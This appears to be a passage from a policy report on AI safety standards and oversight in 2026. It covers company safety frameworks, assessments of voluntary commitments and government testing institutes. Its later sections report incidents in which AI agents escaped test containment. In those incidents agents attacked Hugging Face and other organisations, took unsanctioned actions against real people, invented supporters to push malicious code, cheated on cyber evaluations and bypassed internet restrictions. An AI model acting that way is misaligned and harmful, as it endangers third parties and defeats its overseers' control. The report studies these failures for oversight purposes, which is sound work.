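On 27 November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency around the standards' development (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). By then the first standard had been in legal effect for more than a month. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply.

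### NIST's framework and its "zero drafts"

NIST invited comments on successive drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework and received about 400 sets from more than 240 organisations. The framework organises risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) but sets no limit on acceptable risk, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had failed to follow it.

The later profile for generative AI is more specific, listing 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions. The executive order gave NIST 270 days to produce it, and NIST published it on the last day. NIST met the deadline partly because the actions are only suggestions, which gave companies less reason to fight over each one.

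ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to check because an outside auditor can certify that a company follows it. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division have certificates. But the standard covers how a company manages AI, and a certificate does not mean a model has passed a test for dangerous capabilities. Companies also normally choose and pay the certifier, the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

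A government agency that can finish a text without outsiders' consent can also change it for political reasons. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind NIST's generative AI profile, although the profile remained available. In July the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. A consensus committee would be harder to redirect so quickly.

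NIST's "zero drafts" pilot, which began in 2025, is meant to combine an agency's speed with a committee's broader support. NIST collects ideas from the public, writes a first draft, and gives it to a standards body, which can change it before putting it through the usual consensus process. The initial topics included documentation for models and datasets, and methods for testing AI systems. NIST published outlines on both topics for comment in 2025, but this step is too early to show whether the method shortens lead times.

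The European dates suggest that NIST is right to focus on the first draft, since most of the time spent on EN 18286 came before the enquiry. A good first draft could save many months if the delay comes from inexperienced authors or from having hundreds of people write together. It would save less if companies disagree about what a test should require, because they can reopen the argument once the standards body has the text. NIST would also have no veto at that point, so a strict test in its draft could become optional in the published standard.

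## The record of AI standards written by companies

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, ten months before the EU published the AI Act. By December 2025, eleven other companies had published one. Governments asked for many of these frameworks but let the companies decide what to put in them, so the frameworks count as standards written by industry.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
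| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Amazon and Meta join the Forum |
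| February 2025 | The Seoul deadline passes |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes the final version of its framework |
| December 2025 | Twelve companies have frameworks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its framework and drops its pledge to pause |

### From one company's policy to a shared promise

The idea of a frontier AI safety policy came from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the group introduced the idea in 2023 and the first company tried it that September, less than nine months later. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. The idea was easy to copy because each company could set its own limits.

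Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described what a good policy might contain, while stressing that the government was not mandating any combination of measures. It suggested that companies define their risk thresholds through observations specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them.

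The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit in February 2025, about nine months, to publish frameworks. NIST took about as long to write its generative AI profile, and the EU's code of practice took three months longer. The companies were much faster than the consensus committees, but not clearly faster than a public body that had a deadline and could finish without a vote. They also had an easier job, since each could write its own framework without anyone else's agreement.

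Several companies missed the deadline. xAI's final text came 15 months after the Seoul summit. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, but by December 2025 only twelve of the twenty had published anything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) names six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung also signed at Seoul and are missing from METR's list. Publication by 60% of signatories after 19 months is respectable for a promise without penalties, but some developers of powerful models had still not published, and others, such as DeepSeek, never signed.

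### What the frameworks have in common

Most of the frameworks set a threshold for each dangerous capability and specify safeguards for models that cross it. In the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, for example, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

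METR compared the twelve frameworks. All describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the framework. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven discuss how to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, although a company that tests inadequately can miss the capabilities its framework is designed to address.

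The Frontier Model Forum has tried to turn its members' testing methods into shared practice. The simplest method in its *Frontier Capability Assessments* compares a new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe. For example, if the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, the company may not need to test further. If it scores higher, testers can check for a skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. If no such obstacle remains, they can run a simulation in which some novices attempt a long series of steps with the model and others without it, and compare the success rates. This simulation resembles the randomised trial that Righetti proposed as a starting point for designing tests.

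These reports give a newcomer a useful picture of what the leading companies do, but they are not yet standards that others could follow to repeat the work. The Frontier Model Forum calls its account a snapshot and accepts any other method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety. Its earlier brief, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, says that researchers have little scientific consensus to draw on. The brief recommends that testers vary the wording of their prompts. It also suggests publishing some test questions so that outsiders can judge the test, and hiding the rest so that developers cannot train a model on the answers.

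### What the frameworks leave undefined

Companies set different thresholds for biological weapons. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures the extra harm against a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks it has described.

These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of novices could complete a dangerous procedure with the tools of 2021, 8% with AI models already on sale, and 9% with a new model. OpenAI might reasonably decide that the new model had crossed its threshold, because it adds seven percentage points to the 2021 figure, while Meta might decide that it enabled nothing unique, because it adds only one point to what people can already do.

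Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors' models, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. In the example above, ten releases that each added one percentage point would raise the novices' success rate from 8% to 18%, yet each company could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference.

The Forum's brief defends measuring the risk a model adds, on the grounds that a model that repeats what a search engine already provides does little new harm. That is reasonable if the baseline stays fixed, as OpenAI's does. If the baseline is updated as new models reach the market, the measurement misses the risk that accumulates across releases.

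Other terms are just as open to interpretation. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects earlier criticisms, including that observers could reasonably disagree about how to interpret "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's first framework. Anthropic had not yet defined its highest thresholds. The leading companies were still far from having thresholds that different observers would apply in the same way, more than a year after the British government asked for them.

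Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, suggests breaking each dangerous capability into the smaller skills it requires. For example, a model that can take over a company's network must first be able to find a way in, and a test for that skill is easier to specify than a test for "severe harm". He wants the Forum to agree on a list of such skills and a body such as ISO or NIST to turn the list into a formal standard. The Forum could agree quickly because few companies are involved, but the formal standard could take about three years if it goes at the pace of ISO/IEC 42001, and the list might need replacing by then.

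### A protocol that spread quickly

Companies can agree on a precise text when they all gain from it, as they often do with interoperability standards. In April 2025 Google released Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) built by different firms find one another and exchange work. About 150 organisations have taken it up, although some may have only announced support without building it into a product.

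Security was the weaker part. Security researchers objected that a hostile agent could exaggerate its abilities to attract tasks and the private data attached to them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025), a report with funding from Google's charitable arm, also lists deficits in security, privacy and trust among the gaps in efforts to connect AI systems. A firm that joins early benefits from the connection at once, while its customers may suffer much of the harm from a leak.

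### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

The 2023 White House commitments cover eight subjects, including outside testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only if it had itself published enough evidence.

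The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed a year after the first group. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

Companies averaged 92% on the commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that don't make models for generating either got the points automatically. On the security of model weights, the paper gives an average of 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir's score is zero in the text and 100% in the tables. Both averages are low, but a company may have good security and prefer not to describe it.

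Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76% of them. Two people answering at random, with the same share of yeses, would have agreed about half the time, so 76% is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers settled their disagreements by discussion and published their reasons, so a company can at least contest a particular point.

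Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, against 41% for the other companies. Membership was largely enough to earn one of the 30 points, which explains only about three percentage points of the gap. The Forum may have helped its members, but they are also the large developers to whom the commitments are most relevant. Protecting model weights, for example, is barely relevant to a company that hardly develops models.

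Some companies rated themselves more highly than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The White House had not created a way to settle such disagreements.

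The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed what companies did. A company that was testing its models before July 2023 and continued would get the same points as one that started testing because of its commitment. Researchers have no record of AI companies' earlier practices comparable to the emissions reports that King and Lenox used.

### How the frameworks compare with practice in older industries

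Stelling and colleagues judged the texts of the twelve frameworks, not the companies' behaviour, against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% for partial treatment, and 100% for exemplary treatment.

Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. None promised to let outside testers write up their findings without interference, so a company could still suppress an unwelcome report. Seven had nothing on internal audit. Companies scored highest on procedures that are easy to describe. Anthropic, for instance, scored 100% for basing its test schedule on both fixed intervals and increases in computing power.

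A framework that combined the industry's best treatment of each criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues take this as evidence that companies could triple the median score using practices their rivals already accept. The figure probably overstates what is feasible, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favors scores where the graders happened to be generous. The combined practices might also cost a company much more than the selection any one rival has adopted.

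The graders were not entirely independent either. They worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. One of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the proposal they took their criteria from. They disclosed the work for G42 and published their reasoning for all 780 scores, which makes bias easier to detect but does not remove it.

More basically, these assessments scored whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. A company could set a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it and still score well. It could also ignore its framework. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share its test results.

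### The 2026 index

The *AI Safety Index*, the most recent assessment, was published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for a safety framework was a B−. No company did better than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

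Mistral replied that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. The objection has some merit because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that runs on other people's computers. But testing before release matters at least as much for open models as for closed ones, because open models can also help attackers and their developers have fewer ways to respond.

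The three failing companies may have received those grades partly because they did not answer the institute's survey. The experts used public data and information from the companies, and only one other company did not respond. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

The table compares the three assessments for companies that appear in at least two of them.

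| Company | White House commitments, Wang and colleagues | Text of the framework, Stelling and colleagues | Rank among nine, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | 20% | 3 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 4 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not included |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not included |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not included |
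| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not included |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | 7 |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead all three assessments, which suggests that the result does not depend on one group's choice of questions. But it may depend on disclosure, because each assessment gives higher marks to companies that publish more. None of them scored a public body's document by the same criteria, so the companies' low marks do not show that a public body would have written something better. NIST's framework would presumably also score badly on risk tolerance, since it sets no limit on acceptable risk.

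### Quick to revise, easy to weaken

A company can change its framework without outside approval, and such changes have sometimes improved it. In January 2025, Pistillo pointed out that OpenAI's first framework did not cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. By the end of that year, OpenAI's second version covered models that deliberately do badly on tests or undermine their safeguards, and Google DeepMind's third version covered manipulation and misalignment. The European committee was then still drafting most of its standards.

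xAI used the same freedom differently. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber capability, and the final framework of August no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues say that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise. Here the order of events makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

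Anthropic's change mattered more because its policy had been the model for the others. The old version committed the company to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The new version also introduced published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Outsiders may learn more from these about what the company is doing, but the documents do not oblige it to stop development.

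The argument for withdrawing Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of what other companies do is based on competition. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a less careful rival and pauses for six months. The rival would reach the dangerous capability first, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and only three months later than Anthropic would have. Anthropic would also lose revenue and influence. On this view, the promise is either harmful or one the company would break under pressure, so it is more honest to withdraw it in advance.

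This argument leaves out some benefits of pausing. Each dangerous model is another target for thieves, so one fewer is still a gain, and a leading company that stops may persuade governments that the danger is real. The new condition is also weak if other companies copy it. At most one company can have a significant lead over all its competitors, and in a close race none does, so every company could keep its promise without pausing. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as a significant lead.

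Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the index's reviewers said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Axios concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative. If the companies' reasoning about competition is right, a rule that bound all of them would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing, but no company can write such a rule alone.

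Penalties for violating companies' own standards only partly solve this problem. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Fines make a company more likely to keep a precise promise, but also give it a reason to make the promise vaguer.

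## Government testing institutes at work, and the incidents of 2026

A government can influence how companies test AI models without passing a law. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does so mainly by testing the models itself. It cannot approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out, and it relies on companies for access. Its influence comes from finding problems developers missed and from getting other testers to use its methods.

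### From access to publication

Testing starts with a voluntary agreement that gives testers access to a model, often before release and with some safeguards switched off. Testers want to measure what the model is able to do, because a model that refuses every dangerous request may still be able to help, and an attacker who got past the refusals could use that ability.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or up to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two trying to draw out the model's abilities by hand. In the most serious cases, experts attack the model for several weeks, and AISI may run a trial comparing people who use the model with people who don't. Testing a model through all three tiers would probably take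 more than a month.

The tiers save time, but they make the programme depend on the automated tests that come first. If those tests flag only 80% of dangerous models, the programme can catch at most 80%, however good the later tests are. AISI acknowledged that nobody yet knew how well results in one tier predict results in the next.

AISI also wanted to decide in advance which results would put a model over a danger threshold. Companies now set these thresholds themselves in their safety frameworks, so a threshold published by AISI would come close to being a standard. AISI has an advantage in setting thresholds because working out how a model could cause harm often requires secret information about attackers.

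After testing a model, AISI sends its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problems and reports back. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a republished New York Times article, reports that AISI's staff got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. They had found major gaps in every leading model they tested. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered. This is good evidence that a public tester can find flaws that companies miss, although the companies might have found some of them later.

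By January 2026 AISI had published detailed performance tests of only two models, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. AISI had also published totals for 22 unnamed models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts, or about one in 29. These totals show that the problem is widespread, but a buyer can't use them to work out which model is safer.

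AISI published more results on named models during 2026. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than earlier OpenAI models. The attacks happened only in simulations, with OpenAI's cyber misuse filters switched off. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Companies have little commercial reason to publicize such results about their newest products.

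### Tools that do some of the work of a standard

AISI also gives away Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, which it released in April 2024. Two laboratories that run the same test in Inspect with the same settings can compare their scores, so shared software can serve some of the purposes of a written standard. Testers can adopt it immediately, without waiting for a committee to vote. In June 2026 AISI added an Engineering Playbook that explains the rest of its testing system, for organisations interested in "building their own AISI".

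Testers who share software still have to choose which settings to use. AISI found that letting a model use more computing power during a test changes its measured ability and even how fast the field seems to be advancing.

Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to differences between the British and American tests. Their objection is reasonable, since a company can't easily prepare for two sets of requirements. But while the science is immature, two different tests may catch more problems than one.

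In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer without solving the problem can earn a high score that is weak evidence of its hacking ability. A test specification therefore has to cover how to look for cheating as well as how to score the answers.

AISI also found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. A standard that relies on companies controlling who uses their models may therefore stay useful for only a few months before similar abilities become available without those controls.

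Governments are also writing guidance together through an international network of testing institutes, founded in 2024, whose ten members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. AISI (2026) announced in July that the network had completed its first guidance on best practice, roughly two years after the network was founded. Governments can therefore also be slow, even when they trust one another and have no products to defend.

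### The American centre has less money and less independence

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, is part of NIST. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

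| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 100 | Fewer than a third as many |
| Money | £360 million in government backing | About $15 million in 2026 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, including classified testing |
| Publication | Regular, often with models named | Reportedly stopped in June 2026 |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The funding figures are not directly comparable. The British figure appears to cover several years, since Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. CAISI's $15 million is $10 million from Congress plus half of a two-year loan.

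CAISI still does a lot of testing with that money. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow it to test models before and after release. Companies often supply versions of their models with fewer safeguards, and experts from other agencies can take part in the testing.

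But political leaders have repeatedly interfered with the centre. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about the three new testing agreements. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

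The ban was apparently incomplete, because in July AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on its website. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability, a result the administration had no obvious reason to hide. If CAISI can publish only results that suit the government, the public can't treat its silence about other models as evidence that they are safe.

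CAISI also had little influence over the year's largest decisions about AI models. According to Transformer, it was only peripherally involved in the government's decisions to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable and to delay GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested the restricted model days before it went offline, but senior officials and business leaders with access to the president had more influence.

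AISI has no legal power over companies either, but it has better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of the British intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director. These ties help explain its influence, but they may not protect it for long, because a new prime minister could choose different advisers.

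### The NSA sets the threshold and applies it

In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA a role in testing AI models. Under Executive Order 14409, national security officials develop a classified benchmark for the models' cyber abilities. A model that meets the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

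The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside expert able to catch mistakes. A threshold set too low would delay harmless models, while one set too high would let a dangerous model skip government review. Developers and the public can't tell which mistake the NSA is making if they can't see the threshold. NIST's reliance on the NSA for the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG shows that the worry is realistic.

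Some secrecy may be justified, because developers could train a model to do badly on a published test, and attackers might learn from a detailed threshold which abilities are most useful. But an agency can hide the questions and still publish the method. NIST, for example, started a testbed in July that scores models on sequestered data.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. However, many of them work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, than of the developers.

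The 30-day limit may also be too short for difficult cases. AISI's first two tiers of testing would fit within it, but several further weeks of expert work probably would not. The NSA could save time by working with the developer before the 30 days begin, but only if the developer agrees.

### Access can disappear

AISI's access to American models depends on the companies and, increasingly, on the US government. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. It published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. By September, it had acknowledged in a letter that no organisation outside the US had access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

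The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* summarises a Politico report, based on anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all.

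In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan admitted that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". So a foreign government, as well as the companies, can limit how much AISI learns. A law requiring access would help with companies that want to sell in Britain, but perhaps not before a model reaches the British market.

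### Three failures of containment

In July 2026 two developers and AISI discovered or disclosed that AI agents had attacked outsiders during tests.

| Tester | What happened | When | When the tester knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic | Models breached three organisations | In tests dating back to April | By 30 July |
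| AISI | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations | 25–28 July | 28 July |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how OpenAI's test of hacking ability scored them.

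Anthropic blamed misconfigured tests for its models' breaches, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). AISI, by contrast, had given its agents internet access on purpose.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cyber challenge with seven models. Agents went beyond the test in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to support it, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases whether the agents succeeded depended on human vigilance.

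Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent believe it could solve the challenge only by going outside its scope. AISI is still unsure how much the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

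In this incident, a public body made a mistake that it had the expertise to avoid. AISI already used finer controls on internet access in all its other evaluations. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. Its own figures were a reason to do so. Models completed less than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% two years later. In April 2026, its researchers had reported that an agent inside one of their closed test environments worked out AISI's name and the identity of a human operator. The finding about widespread cheating came a week before the incident.

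AISI detected the problem faster than OpenAI did, and it stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. One case on each side is too few to conclude that governments handle such problems better. The alert also came from AISI's general security monitoring, because nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran.

Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that some commentators suspected the companies' incidents were publicity stunts to show how powerful their products were. The AISI case makes that less plausible, since AISI sells no models and the incident could have damaged its reputation.

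### What the testers changed

OpenAI concluded that isolating its models should not be its only safeguard. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses in which models have tools. A model must also pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and then to the public.

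These changes came too late to prevent another incident. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around internet restrictions, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI hopes to build towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. AISI began a programme on safety cases in August 2024 and published a template that November. OpenAI may have drawn on this work, but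 the nuclear power and aviation industries used safety cases long before either organisation did.

Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most testing about nine weeks after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access. AISI also planned an independent review by METR. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, says companies can't be left to "mark their own homework", and the same applies to a public body after an incident.

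OpenAI's pause delays its own models, but AISI's pause leaves the government less informed while companies carry on. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra during AISI's pause. AISI could still study Astra in simulations, which put no outsiders at risk but may be less realistic.

### Recommended practice after the incidents

Both governments turned these lessons into advice in October. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, sets out the practices that AISI considers most urgent. AISI argues that some risks now arise while companies are still developing a model, so testing just before release is too late for those risks. It wants to develop the practices with companies and others rather than mandate them, and expects that the results could later inform formal standards.

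This order has an advantage over starting with a formal committee, because companies can find out whether a practice works before anyone negotiates the wording. But AISI needs the companies' cooperation, and companies may be most eager to help with practices they already follow.

The American advice came four days later. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), contains ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents like those of July. The text took about five months from NIST's workshop on the subject in May, much less than any of the government-ordered standards in the earlier comparison. The agencies could adapt existing cybersecurity guidance, and they did not need companies to agree to binding limits.

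Some of the practices are easy to check. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that testers should let agents reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway. An outsider can inspect the list of approved addresses. But the list might not have stopped AISI's worst case. AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, and if the list had included GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its malicious code, only the monitoring could have caught it.

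A much weaker practice is for organisations to start or resume work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. AISI had considered and accepted the risk of internet access, so a rule that depends on the same people's judgement would probably have changed little.

The definition of an incident also needs work. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that break the operator's explicit or implicit rules. Including implicit rules matters because AISI had not told its agents to stay away from real people. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in The National Law Review, treats an action as instructed if an attacker planted the instruction. It is less clear how to classify an action when another agent left the instruction, as happened at AISI.

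The agencies also ask companies to report incidents and near-misses voluntarily to CAISSI and the NSA. CAISSI could use these reports to warn other developers, as INPO warns nuclear plants, but only if companies report their mistakes and the administration lets it share the warnings.

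## Who sets research priorities, measured by papers, surveys and grants

The American agencies could adapt existing cybersecurity guidance, but they had much less to draw on for testing models that can detect when they are being tested, which is still an open research problem. How soon somebody solves it depends partly on who decides what researchers work on.

### Five ways to steer researchers

Governments and companies influence what researchers study by funding some questions and not others, controlling access to models and computing power, publishing lists of open problems, building benchmarks (shared tests that let researchers compare results), and hiring people. They rarely order researchers to study something.

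| Lever | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Grants open to outside researchers | Their own research staff, and gifts to outside funds |
| Models and computing power | Negotiated access to some unreleased models, and computing time for grant holders | The models themselves, and records of how people use them |
| Problem lists | Published research agendas | The dangers listed in their safety frameworks |
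| Benchmarks | Free testing software and bounties for new tests | The tests they choose to report when they launch a model |
| Hiring | More than 100 technical staff at UK AISI | Much larger research groups |

Companies influence research most through their control over access to their systems and data, and other forms of influence, such as funding, often depend on that access. A government can pay a university to study whether chatbots make lonely teenagers worse off, but the study will be limited if the company doesn't share the conversations.

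### What companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. It sorts each paper into one of eleven categories, mostly based on the title and abstract.

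Of the 80 papers, 50 fell into two categories. Thirty-one were on enhancing human feedback, which means improving how people's judgments guide a model's training, and 19 were on interpretability, which tries to work out a model's reasoning from its internal numbers. Nine were on safety evaluations, the research closest to a testing standard. No papers fell under the risks that arise when AI systems interact, or under "control", which aims to stop a model from doing damage even if it is trying to.

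Companies with a count of zero may still have done relevant research. Google DeepMind had published work on interacting AI systems, but the search missed it for reasons such as the first author working elsewhere or the title lacking the right keywords. Companies also keep some safety research private, sometimes for good reasons, such as to avoid helping attackers.

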